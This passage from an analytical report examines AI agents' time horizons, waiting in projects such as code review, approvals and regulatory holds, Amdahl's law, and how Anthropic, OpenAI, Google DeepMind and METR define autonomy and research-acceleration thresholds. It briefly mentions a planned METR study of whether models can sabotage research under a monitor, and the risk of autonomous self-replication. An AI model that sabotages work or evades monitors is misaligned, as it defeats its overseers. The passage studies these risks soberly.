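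These results bear on Cotra's argument in two ways. First, the models were the same, so much of what a team of agents can do depends on how someone divides and coordinates the work, which a time horizon measured on one agent would miss. Second, dividing the work was expensive. In the cheapest run, Claude Opus 4.8 did the planning and produced a small fraction of the text, yet it accounted for about two-thirds of the $1,339 bill. The workers used a cheaper model and cost $411. Using Fable 5 without a cheaper partner cost $20,057, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*. Lin concludes that a large project needs the strongest models at only a few moments, including the original division and the main design decisions. This fits Cotra's objection that splitting is the hard part, although here it took hours, not months.

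The experiment compared one team with another, so it does not show that the job needed a team. In MirrorCode, after all, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a 16,000-line program almost perfectly in 14 hours.

The rewriting of Bun, a set of tools for running JavaScript programs, is the best test on software that people already use. Jarred Sumner, who leads the project and works at Anthropic, wrote the first version alone in a year, according to his account for Bun (2026). In May 2026 he used up to 64 copies of Claude at once to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust. *Bun завершил перенос с Zig на Rust* (2026), a Russian news report, states that the agents converted 535,496 lines in 11 days, at a cost of about $165,000 in model use. One agent wrote code, two looked for errors and another applied the corrections. The new version passed the whole existing test suite on six platforms before Sumner's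 team adopted it.

Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year, or roughly 6,000 hours. If he is right, Anthropic's agents finished a three-year solo project in 11 days, far beyond any horizon that METR has measured. But the 11 days cover only the conversion. The team found 19 places where the new version broke something that used to work, and says it has fixed them. After the conversion, it also ran 11 rounds of security checks. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, points out that by 27 July, 11 weeks after the last release, the project had not released a new version. The number of changes proposed by its automated account and still awaiting a decision had nearly doubled in 18 days, from 1,277 to 2,475. Anthropic was already using the new version in its own coding product by then, so it worked, but reviewing what the agents produced took much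 longer than producing it.

The largest team worked on Fermat's Last Theorem. In September 2026 Anthropic published a version of the proof that a computer can check line by line. A researcher and dozens of agents wrote 13 million lines in 11 days. The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project, and the researchers solved this with a platform that recorded how each statement depended on smaller ones. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, reports that 1,000 agents repeated the work in 28.7 hours that November, without that platform or a researcher directing them. They used a shared database to claim tasks and leave notes, and their proof was one-seventh as long.

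The second run supports Cotra's suggestion that agents could do the record-keeping a large project needs, and the agents did it with a general-purpose database rather than specialised software. The run is weaker evidence that agents could divide a project from scratch. One agent led and assigned work to the other 999, but Anthropic had given them 60 statements to prove, 59 of which were milestones on the way to the theorem, and 47 lemmas (smaller results) already proved in the September run. The models had also improved since September, so the difference between the two runs does not measure the effect of team size.

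In all five projects, people had specified the goal in detail beforehand, and a computer could check much of the result. Cotra made the same reservation about the compiler and the browser in March, saying that agents already seemed to have horizons above 100 hours on extremely well-specified software, but not on the looser tasks in METR's suite. The later projects strengthen the case for long horizons on well-specified work. The November results that Faisal describes are discouraging for looser tasks, because the same models that finish a week's work with a checkable answer still do worse than people when the work calls for judgment, as deciding how to divide an unfamiliar project does.

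## Waiting for experiments, approvals and feedback

A project can need little work and still take a long time, as the botanist's did, because some steps depend on things nobody on the team can hurry. Suppose a programmer fixes a bug in twenty minutes on Friday afternoon, and a colleague reviews the change in ten minutes on Monday morning. The fix has taken half an hour of work but nearly three days of calendar time.

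If the programmer had another bug to work on that afternoon, the wait added no person-hours, but the first fix still arrived on Monday. A wait can also hold up a worker without holding up the project, as when an engineer watches a test run while colleagues carry on with the other parts. An employer paying wages cares about idle workers, while someone waiting for the result cares only about delays that make the project finish later.

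### A six-week project with eight hours of agent work

In March 2026 Kwa sketched a project that METR might carry out once it has much stronger AI agents, to test whether AI models can sabotage research while a monitor watches them. He gave a length for every step, and the table shows the steps on a calendar.

| Step | Length | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher thinks up ideas and writes a design | 2 days | 1–2 |
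| Agent writes the tasks and sets up the experiments | 3 hours | 3 |
| A METR leader gives provisional approval | 2 days | 3–4 |
| Agent runs the tests on public models | 5 days | within 5–14 (overlaps) |
| Researcher and agent repair broken tasks | 3 days | within 5–14 (overlaps) |
| Contractors check a sample of the results | 6 days | within 5–14 (overlaps) |
| METR waits for access to a laboratory's unreleased model | 10 days | 5–14 (overlaps) |
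| Agent fine-tunes public models | 10 days | 5–14 (overlaps) |
| Agent analyses the results and drafts a report | 1 hour | 15 |
| Agent tests the unreleased and fine-tuned models | 2 days | 15–16 |
| Researcher reads what those models did | 2 days | 17–18 |
| Agent revises the analysis | 1 hour | 19 |
| Researcher and agent write the post | 2 days | 19–20 |
| METR's leaders review it | 5 days | 21–25 |
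| The laboratory reviews it before publication | 14 days | 26–39 |
| Agent works in the comments | 2 hours | 40 |
| METR's leaders review it again | 3 days | 40–42 |

The steps would take 66 days one after another, and the overlaps reduce that to Kwa's figure of about 42. His description could also mean that the approval on days 3 and 4 overlaps with the tests, which would make the total about 40. The agent's own steps add up to seven hours, and Kwa allows about eight to cover small jobs. He does not count the time the tests take to run.

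Approvals and reviews take 24 of the 42 days, experiments and the wait for model access take 12, and the researcher's own thinking, reading and writing take six. The researcher is also busy on three of the experiment days, so the project needs about nine days of their time. One person could run four such projects side by side, each still taking six weeks, if no two needed attention at once.

Shortening a step makes a project finish sooner only if the step is on the longest chain of dependent steps. Shortening the ten-day wait for model access would save no time, because the fine-tuning runs over the same ten days. Removing both would save at most four days, because the contractors need six for their checks. The laboratory's 14-day review overlaps with no other step, so each day cut from it would bring publication a day closer.

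### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law covers speeding up one part of a job as well as adding processors. Its formula is:

*S* = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*)

Here *p* is the share of the original time that the improved part takes, *s* is how many times faster that part becomes, and *S* is how many times faster the whole becomes. The remaining share, 1 − *p*, does not change. However large *s* gets, *S* cannot exceed 1 ÷ (1 − *p*).

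Kwa's project lasts 42 days, or 1,008 clock hours, and the agent works for eight of them, so *p* is about 0.008. If the agent's work became instant, *S* would be 1.008. METR would save eight hours out of six weeks, or 0.8%.

Kwa estimates that the agent's first three-hour step would have taken more than two weeks in 2024. With two extra weeks the project would have lasted at least 56 days, so automating this step made it about a third faster. The agent now takes so little of the project's time that speeding it up further would make little difference.

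The formula assumes that the parts do not overlap. Using it for the wait for model access, where they do overlap, would give a predicted saving of 24% (with *p* at 10 ÷ 42), but the true saving is zero.

### The exercise behind the sketch

Kwa's timeline accompanied his account of a tabletop exercise, *We spent 2 hours working in the future*, in METR's *Notes*, a series METR describes as rough updates and speculation. One manager and two researchers played themselves, with their real priorities, and pretended to have AI systems with a time horizon of about 200 hours. Everybody else in the scenario still had the technology of February 2026, when the best horizon was about 12 hours. METR expected to reach the 200-hour level in 12 to 18 months. At the pace Faisal reported in November, the best models would reach it around July 2027, within that range.

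Kwa ran the game. Each fifteen-minute turn represented half a day, with five minutes for a team meeting and ten for about five hours of simulated work. The players typed their own actions and their agents' actions into a shared spreadsheet, hour by hour. On tasks as easy to check as METR's usual ones, the imagined agents succeeded half the time when the task would take a human 200 hours and 80% of the time when it would take 40. Kwa decided how well they did on vaguer tasks.

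After four turns, or two simulated days, most people estimated that they had worked three to five times as fast as they would have in February 2026. Kwa notes that if a 17-fold longer horizon makes people three times as fast, speed grows roughly as the horizon to the power 0.39. Doubling the horizon would then make people only about 31% faster. With the fivefold estimate, the power would be 0.57 and each doubling would make them about 48% faster.

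These numbers are weak, and Kwa asks readers not to rely on them. Three people at one organisation estimated their own imaginary output, and he suspects they overestimated how much they would have finished. A larger problem is that the game lasts only two days, so a 14-day review cannot delay anything in it. The players were therefore estimating how much work they got through, not how soon a project would be done. A team could do three times as much work in two days and still hardly shorten a six-week project.

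The players' experience of the game is more useful. Agents carried out ideas as soon as people had them, so the players spent their time deciding what to do and checking results. On the second day, one researcher, Nate Rush, found that just understanding what his colleagues' agents had built took up all his attention. Another player, Cunningham, was soon limited by starting new runs and getting feedback from other people.

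In METR's evaluations, repairs and checks stretch a day of runs into one or two weeks, so making the runs instant would save between 7% and 14% of that time. Before the runs, staff also have to arrange access to the model and choose the software through which it will use tools.

### How long code waits for review

Code review provides the best measurements of waiting, because review software records when each change arrives and when someone responds. *Mining Code Review Data to Understand Waiting Times Between Acceptance and Merging* (Kudrjavets, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) examined 350,043 reviews from open-source projects that use the review tools Gerrit or Phabricator. The median change waited four or five hours for a first response and about two days to be merged (added to the main code).

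After a reviewer approves a change on Phabricator, somebody has to merge it by hand. On a typical change, the wait between approval and merging took up 29% to 63% of the total review time, depending on the project. In about half the cases, nothing happened during that wait. On Gerrit, which merges approved changes automatically, the wait was about 1% of review time. Kudrjavets and colleagues point out that engineers can do other work while a change sits idle, so the wait delays the change but doesn't necessarily waste their time.

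Some changes also take much longer than the median. For LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools, the median time to merge was about 70 hours and the average was 378. A project of twenty changes, each waiting for the one before, would take far longer than twenty times the median, because a few very slow reviews would account for most of the total.

Code review is faster at companies than in the Linux project, though it varies between companies. According to *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023), industry usually expects a response within 24 hours, while Linux contributors may wait more than a week in busy periods. Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues studied nine million changes at Google for *Modern Code Review* (2018) and found that the entire review took a median of under four hours, compared with 15 to 24 hours in earlier studies of other companies' projects. Google's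 developers spent a median of 2.6 hours a week reviewing about four changes each, or roughly 40 minutes per change, so even there most of the time a review took was probably spent waiting.

Some of this waiting is easy to remove. Microsoft built a service that works out who is holding up an overdue change and reminds that person. *Nudge* (2020) reports that the service cut completion times by more than 60% on average across 8,500 changes. A reminder adds no labour or skill, so the time saved must have been waiting time. Developers also notice the delays. In *Identifying Factors Contributing to Bad Days for Software Developers* (2024), changes stuck for reasons outside the team's control scored highest of all the listed obstacles, just ahead of feeling that one had got nothing done.

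### Review when AI writes the code

AI has made code much faster to write, and more of the burden now falls on reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer told them in June 2025 to double their output of merged changes within a year. They reached that target in ten months. Compared with early 2025, the number of changes more than tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Changes written with AI took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month.

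The company mostly coped by having people review less. The share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a person's written comment fell from 39% to 21%. Overall delays then came back down. But among changes that did get a careful human review, the slowest tenth still took at least 73 hours in 2026, up from about 63 before the surge. The share of changes that the company later had to undo did not rise, which is somewhat reassuring, but He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects and does not show how easy the code will be to maintain.

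Public code shows the same trade-off between speed and attention. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) finds that an AI reviewer's first comments typically arrive within one to five minutes. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) finds that changes by AI agents merge faster than people's, but fewer of them get a review. In the sample behind *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026), 58% of the agents' merged changes went in within six minutes, while those that drew any review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours. Many of the fast merges on public sites had no reviewer to wait for, so these results are consistent with the finding by He and colleagues that AI-written changes were slower once a person had started reviewing them.

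### Where a developer's week goes

Records of how people spend their time are less useful for studying waiting. In *Time Warp*, Kumar, Goel and colleagues (2025) asked 484 Microsoft developers how they had spent the previous week. Meetings and communication took about 12% of it, writing new code 11%, debugging 9%, designing systems 6% and reviewing code 5%. Only 8% of those invited replied, and they answered from memory during a company-wide push on security.

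The questionnaire listed sixteen activities, not including waiting. People do other work while they wait, so a survey of their hours will show hardly any waiting even if every project is late.

Amdahl's law can also be applied to labour using the surveys. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) collects several in which active coding takes 11% to 16% of the working week, so making that part instant would speed up a developer by at most 12% to 19%. But the same review cites a study in which coding took more than 60% of the time, because it counted related work such as debugging. At 60%, the maximum speedup is 2.5 times. Anyone applying the law to a whole job therefore has to specify which work the AI speeds up.

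### Delays set by law

Reviewers can hurry when somebody reminds them, but some waits have a legal minimum. Under section 312.40 of the US drug regulations, a company that wants to test a new drug in people for the first time must wait 30 days after the Food and Drug Administration receives its application, unless the agency clears the trial sooner. The agency can also order a hold, which extends the wait. An AI system that wrote the application in an hour would reduce the writing time but would not shorten the 30-day wait.

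Natural processes also cause delays. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the example that no amount of intelligence can reveal the effects of taking a drug for decades before those decades have passed. These delays are harder to remove than a slow review, because changing a regulation would not shorten them.

### Eight times the code

Anthropic also reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. It warned that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, and added that human review had become a new bottleneck.

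In July, Kwa (2026) worked out what the figure might mean for research. Suppose that research output *Y* depends on the amount of code *q*ₙ and the amount of everything else *q*ₒ, such as thinking, writing and discussion:

*Y* = *q*ₙ^*β* × *q*ₒ^(1 − *β*)

Here *β* is the share of time that researchers spent on code before AI. If AI speeds up only the coding, *q*ₒ stays the same, and multiplying the code by *M* multiplies output by

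*U* = *M*^*β*

If *M* is 8 and *β* is one half, *U* is the square root of 8, so eight times as much code makes a researcher only about 2.8 times as productive, because the other half of the job has not changed.

Amdahl's law seems to set a lower ceiling, because if coding is half the work, making it instant can only double the speed. The results differ because Amdahl's law holds the mix of work fixed, as it is in a single project with a set list of steps. Kwa's model lets researchers change the mix by choosing projects that use more code. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, the model would become Amdahl's law, and nobody would have reason to write more than twice as much code. Kwa takes the eightfold increase as evidence that the proportions are not fixed.

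That inference holds only if the extra code is useful. Kwa gives three reasons it may not be: AI may use more lines for the same job, it may encourage people to write things of little use, and people may write code because it has become fun. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers' changes were roughly 1.8 times as long when they could use AI, with a wide margin of error. Kwa gets a gain of 1.8 to 2.1 after adjusting for that and assuming that AI speeds up important code less than trivial code. His central estimate is about 2.5. Some of his METR colleagues disagree with his conclusions.

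A faster researcher still has to wait for experiments, which need computing power. Kwa uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of research is proportional to researcher speed to the power 0.55 times computing power to the power 0.45. With the same computing power, researchers who are 2.8 times as productive advance research only about 1.8 times as fast. The exponents are a guess, but they fit Anthropic's statement in April that AI had fallen well short of doubling the company's overall pace.

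### Guessing ahead

The strongest reply to this is that people can keep working during a wait if they can predict its outcome. Kwa calls this speculative execution, after the way processors start on instructions before knowing whether a program will need them. Researchers could start long experiments that they may not need, and agents could guess the results and carry on. Cunningham suggests attaching predictions to every draft report of what particular colleagues would say and what a survey or benchmark would find. The writer could then fix the predictable problems first and ask real people only about the rest.

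Kwa's timeline gives some idea of how much time this could save. If every guess were right, METR could begin the tests without waiting for provisional approval (saving two days), send its draft to the laboratory while its own leaders were still reading it (five days), and skip the final internal review (three days). The project would shrink from 42 days to 32, a far bigger gain than an instant agent would bring. Most of the remaining time is the ten days of fine-tuning and model access and the laboratory's 14-day review. Even if METR correctly predicted what the laboratory would say, it would still need the laboratory's permission to publish.

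Running many branches costs money as well. The first round of tests in Kwa's sketch has 10,000 attempts of a million tokens each, or ten billion in total. If three yes-or-no questions about the design were still open, covering every combination would take eight versions and 80 billion tokens. Somebody would then have to understand the results, which the players in the exercise were already short of time to do. Kwa expects that deciding what to work on and keeping it organised will become a bottleneck.

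A wrong guess does more damage the longer it goes unnoticed. If an agent misjudges a reviewer's main objection on the first day of a 14-day wait, two weeks of work may be based on the mistake. Guessing ahead therefore helps most with small, predictable comments, and least with reviews meant to catch problems nobody on the project has thought of.

### Feedback as a hidden condition of task length

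Feedback also affects what a long time horizon would mean. In January 2026 METR asked whether an AI system with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project entirely on its own, or could replace a person on it only if it got the same feedback the person would get from a manager. METR could not answer, because none of its tasks involve a back-and-forth with a person.

Someone who meets a manager every week for three years gets about 150 chances to hear that the work is going wrong. METR's baseliners had no comparable feedback, but their tasks were short enough that good instructions may have been enough, whereas the instructions for a three-year project are rarely still right in the third year.

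Two AI systems could both have a three-year horizon even if one needs those 150 replies and the other needs none. If each reply takes a working day, the first would spend about seven months waiting, however quickly it works, while the second could finish as fast as its computers allow.

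## What time measure existing AI thresholds use

AI companies have had to write their thresholds without knowing what a three-year horizon would mean. They began with hours of one expert's work. As models surpassed those thresholds, companies turned to the output of whole research teams and the pace of AI progress in calendar time. Anthropic's policy has used each of these measures at some point since 2023, and its published list of changes shows when the wording changed and often why.

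### Two to eight hours

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets voluntary rules for when its models need stronger safeguards. The 2023 version tested for dangerous autonomy with "tasks taking an expert 2-8 hours". The main worry was autonomous replication and adaptation, in which a model copies itself and keeps operating without human help. A model that reached the threshold would automatically have needed stricter safeguards.

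In October 2024 Anthropic kept the threshold in hours but decided that reaching it would only prompt further tests and faster preparation, because the company no longer thought that the abilities it had first considered required the stricter standard. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) calls this level a checkpoint and describes it as the ability to do a wide range of advanced software tasks that would take a domain expert two to eight hours.

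This is solo working time, but it is defined more loosely than METR's, with no success rate and no rule about whether the clock stops while a program runs. The expert could be a maintainer of the code or a newcomer to it, and METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than maintainers on the same issues. Going from two hours to eight takes two doublings, or 14 months at METR's original pace of one doubling every seven months. Models crossed that range faster. Kwa and colleagues put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes in spring 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours by the following February.

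The checkpoint stood in for two thresholds that are harder to test: fully automating the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, and dramatically accelerating AI progress. If a model could not yet do tasks of two to eight hours, Anthropic could rule out both thresholds; otherwise, it had to assess them directly. In February, Anthropic (2026) determined on its policy page that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level threshold, but conceded that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than the company would like. Two weeks later it published a complete rewrite of the policy. Neither the checkpoint nor the entry-level researcher appears in the current text.

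### METR's one month

METR's one-month marker, 167 work-hours, is a forecasting target and triggers no safeguards. In 2025 Kwa and colleagues extrapolated that AI systems would reach it between mid-2028 and mid-2031. At the 3.6-month doubling time that Faisal reported in November 2026, systems that can already do a week's work would reach it around mid-2027.

Kwa and colleagues gave two reasons for choosing a month. The first was Ngo's argument about what a system must be able to do to beat people who have a month for a task. The second was that new employees typically settle in and start to produce value after about a month. A system with a one-month horizon might therefore be able to learn how a company works, as a new employee does, and then do work that requires inside knowledge as well as self-contained jobs.

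The comparison with new employees refers to a calendar month in a workplace, during which the employee works about 167 hours, gets corrections from colleagues and sees how earlier decisions turned out. METR's baseliners get a self-contained task and no colleagues. A system could pass 167-hour tasks of that kind without showing that it can learn a job, so the comparison supports the 167-hour figure only if settling into a job is much like any other long task.

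### Ngo's time-limited experts

In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), Richard Ngo proposed treating artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI as capable as people across most kinds of thinking) as a matter of degree. A system is a *t*-AGI if it beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t* for each task.

A one-second AGI would have to beat people at answering trivia and recognising objects in pictures. A one-hour AGI would have to beat them at exams and most office tasks, such as diagnosing a patient, and a one-day AGI at negotiating business deals and running scientific experiments. Ngo thought a one-year AGI would have to beat people at essentially everything, because longer projects can nearly always be divided into parts that can be done without understanding the whole. Three years later, Cotra made much the same argument about splitting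 projects.

A one-month horizon on METR's chart is less demanding than one-month AGI as Ngo defines it. METR's measure requires a 50% success rate on software tasks, while Ngo's definition requires beating most experts on most cognitive tasks. A system with a one-month (167-hour) horizon fails half of month-long software tasks, so Ngo's statements about founding companies and making discoveries do not automatically apply to it.

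The definition also leaves open whether a month means working hours, as Kwa and colleagues read it, or a month on the clock.

To cover abilities beyond those of any individual, Ngo added a second number. A (*t*, *n*)-AGI beats any group of *n* people working together for time *t*, and he thinks of superintelligence as roughly a (one year, eight billion)-AGI. Because people and time are separate numbers, beating any four people who have eight months is different from beating one person who has 32 months. The measure also reflects the group's coordination problems, so if eleven people would get no more done than ten, the eleventh does not make the group harder to beat.

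Nobody could test an AI against eight billion people. Even a test against four specialists would cost about as much as the specialists' project, so the pair describes a level of ability but doesn't give a practical way to detect it.

### The work of a whole research staff

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, has a threshold for AI that could do all the work of "large, top-tier teams" of researchers or speed it up enormously. The threshold applies to fields where fast progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI. It does not specify a team size or project length.

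The policy is more concrete for AI research, the only field Anthropic currently tests. A company's models meet the threshold if they could fully substitute for all of its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five of the human cost. The specialists' 5,340 hours would cost about $770,000 at the Google engineer's rate that Kwa and colleagues used, so an AI system could do the same work for up to about $3.8 million and still meet the cost condition. The threshold doesn't specify a speed, but a system that took two years to do an eight-month job could hardly count as a full substitute.

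Comparing AI with a whole staff avoids having to estimate how long a single expert would need, and it works even when the work takes skills that no one person has. The drawback is that the standard rises as Anthropic grows, because each researcher it hires adds to the work its models would have to cover.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a similar threshold for machine-learning research. The system must be able to fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI algorithms, at roughly comparable all-inclusive cost. An AI that did the work at three times the cost would meet Anthropic's cost condition but not Google DeepMind's. The framework has a separate threshold for AI progress that speeds up substantially, for example to twice its 2020–2024 rate.

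### Two years of progress in one

Anthropic's policy has a second route to the same threshold, measured in calendar time. In the 2025 version, this route required the effective training compute of the world's most capable model to grow as much in one year as it had in two average years between 2018 and 2024. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with improvements in how well developers use it. Anthropic estimated that computing power had grown 4.2-fold a year, with better algorithms adding a factor of 2.8 and improvements made after training a factor of 3, for a total of about 35-fold a year. Two years of such growth in one would be 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000-fold.

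Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite described AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers. In version 3.1, published in April, Anthropic clarified that it meant the rate of improvement.

The two readings differ widely. Under Greenblatt's formula, researchers who became twice as productive with the same computing power would speed up progress by only about 46%. They would have to become about 3.5 times as productive to double the pace. With any exponent below one for researcher speed, the threshold would be met earlier under the productivity reading. The current policy notes that doubling inputs does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

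Anthropic explains doubling the rate of progress with an example. Suppose a normal year brings 3 times the computing power and 3 times the algorithmic efficiency, a 9-fold gain in effective compute. Doubling that rate would bring about an 81-fold gain in a year (9 × 9), because each year's gain multiplies the last. If computing power still grew only 3-fold, algorithms would have to supply the other 27-fold, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3). The part of the work that AI can speed up would therefore have to go three times as fast to double the overall rate.

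The doubled rate must be twice both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to research and the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three model generations. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for much of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to accelerate further.

Anthropic revised this part in July because people had asked about cases where AI only makes up for a slowdown. Suppose a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress, but AI tools bring it back to normal. Progress is then twice as fast as it would have been without AI, but no faster than before the shortage. Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because the slowdown might keep cancelling the gains. It wants the threshold to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which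 AI speeds up the development of better AI, and admits that this has been hard to turn into a test.

### Did Anthropic cross it?

Whether the pace of AI progress has doubled depends heavily on the baseline. METR's chart illustrates this roughly, although it tracks the best models from all companies and Anthropic's policy does not rely on it. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025, so the current doubling time of 3.6 months is about 1.9 times as fast. But Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 143 days when they used only 2024 models, and the current pace is only about 1.3 times as fast as that. Someone who thinks AI contributed little to research in 2024 would use the faster baseline and conclude that the pace is still some way from doubling.

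Anthropic's August 2026 risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the unredacted report, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed. In the policy's example, a factor of 1.97 would mean a 76-fold gain in a year instead of an 81-fold gain, and nobody measures AI progress finely enough to tell those apart.

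METR also made its own measurement between August and October, using internal data and staff interviews. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought AI's own help explained much of this (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). The policy uses a different baseline. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, nevertheless concluded from METR's report that the threshold had already been crossed. She works at METR but did not take part in the study.

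On 10 November, Anthropic told investors in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, as the policy allows, not on evidence from current ones. The day before, it had written that it did not think Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner sees no contradiction, since one statement is about a single model and the other about where the company's research is going. But the policy makes outside review of a heavily redacted risk report automatic only when the report covers a model that crosses the threshold, and Anthropic's finding is about its rate of progress, not a particular model. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy, can also request a review.

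Checking a calendar threshold of this kind requires confidential data. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Staff surveys are an alternative, but METR (2026) found that the one in Anthropic's February risk report gave little evidence about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were coarse. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the British research organisation GovAI, welcomes the risk reports for their openness but points out that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

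### A fifth of the wall-clock time

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is the clearest about its time measure. A model reaches the "critical" level for self-improvement if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it causes a generational improvement, such as that from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the wall-clock time that equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. The faster pace must also last for several months.

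A fivefold speed-up is very demanding because wall-clock time includes every wait, from training runs to safety tests. With Greenblatt's exponent and the same computing power, researchers would have to be about 19 times as productive, compared with 3.5 times for Anthropic's doubling. A model reaches OpenAI's lower "high" level, which doesn't measure time, if its effect compared with 2024 equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

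### Copies and speed

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025, uses a milestone called the superhuman coder. The forecast behind the scenario defines this as an AI that can do the coding work in AI research 30 times as fast as a company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 copies at that speed for each of its human research engineers, using 5% of its computing power. The milestone does not include choosing which experiments to run.

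Extra copies of an AI help with work that can be divided, like the archive in the earlier example, but they wouldn't shorten the repair project, whose longest chain of dependent tasks takes 1,300 hours. An AI working 30 times as fast would finish that chain in about 43 hours, if none of the work involved waiting. A three-hour test run would still take three hours unless it had more computing power.

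In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, released a new model that instead uses an "automated coder", an AI system that could replace a company's entire coding staff. The definition doesn't specify a number of copies or a speed. It is close to Anthropic's staff-replacement condition, but leaves out researchers.

### The thresholds side by side

| Threshold | Unit | Size of team | Does waiting count? | Who must measure it |
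|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's checkpoint, 2023 to early 2026 | 2 to 8 hours of an expert's work | One | No rule given | Anthropic, with tests that outsiders could copy |
| METR's one month | 167 work-hours | One | No rule given | METR, by timing people or estimating |
| Ngo's *t*-AGI | Time *t*, with hours or clock time left open | One, or *n* in the extended version | No rule given | Nobody in particular |
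| Anthropic's staff replacement | Cost, within a factor of five | Its whole research staff | Not directly | Anthropic |
| Google DeepMind's team automation, February 2025 | Roughly equal cost | Any Google team improving AI algorithms | Not directly | Google DeepMind |
| Anthropic's doubled progress | Two years' progress in one calendar year | None | Yes | Anthropic, or a reviewer with its internal data |
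| OpenAI's "critical" level, April 2025 | One model generation in a fifth of the 2024 wall-clock time | None | Yes | OpenAI |
| Superhuman coder, April 2025 | 30 times the speed of the best engineer | 30 copies per engineer | Only within coding tasks | The company running the copies |
| Automated coder, December 2025 | None | The whole coding staff | Not directly | The company running the system |

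## Which measure a threshold for dangerous autonomy should use

A threshold should trigger stronger safeguards before a model can do serious harm by itself, so it should use a quantity that increases with the danger and that someone can measure. Companies can choose among four measures, each reflecting a different view of where the danger comes from. One expert's hours indicate how much a model can complete without help. Person-months indicate how much skilled labour a group would otherwise have to hire. A large team's calendar time indicates the difficulty of the work that can't be divided among people. Elapsed time indicates how long defenders have to notice and respond.

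### One expert's hours

Solo hours suit a threshold only if the hours a person needs for a task predict whether a model can do it, as they do on METR's tasks. Kwa and colleagues averaged the success rates of all their models on each task, and the logarithm of the human time explained 80% to 83% of the variation in these averages.

METR's tasks are mostly software tasks designed to be hard to split, and in other work task length has little effect on whether a model succeeds. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers judge the output of 41 language models on more than 6,000 tasks from a US Department of Labor catalogue of occupations. The workers thought a manager would accept 60% of the answers without edits, and a tenfold increase in task length lowered that rate by only 6.6 percentage points. On METR's tasks, where the 50% horizon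 is about five times the 80% horizon, a tenfold increase would lower the rate from 60% to about 17%. Length made no detectable difference in roughly half of the job categories that Mertens and colleagues examined.

Because the curve is so flat, a threshold in hours depends almost entirely on the required success rate. The line that Mertens and colleagues fitted reaches 50% success at about 100 hours, 60% at about three hours and 70% at about four minutes.

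Their result may exaggerate the problem. The workers estimated the task lengths themselves, and random errors in those estimates make the line look flatter than it is. Hacking and AI research, which autonomy thresholds are meant to cover, also resemble METR's tasks more than office work in general does. But Nguyen and Fithian note that human time predicted AI success poorly when METR tried its method on video-understanding tasks. A developer would have to check how well human time predicts AI success separately for each kind of danger.

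A threshold in solo hours also assumes that a model that passes tests of a certain length could do real work of that length unaided, but evidence from inside AI companies suggests otherwise. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That implies a 50% horizon of perhaps three hours, when the best models' horizon on METR's tests was about a working week. The gap is wider at higher reliability. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that the 80% horizons implied by general benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figures for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's.

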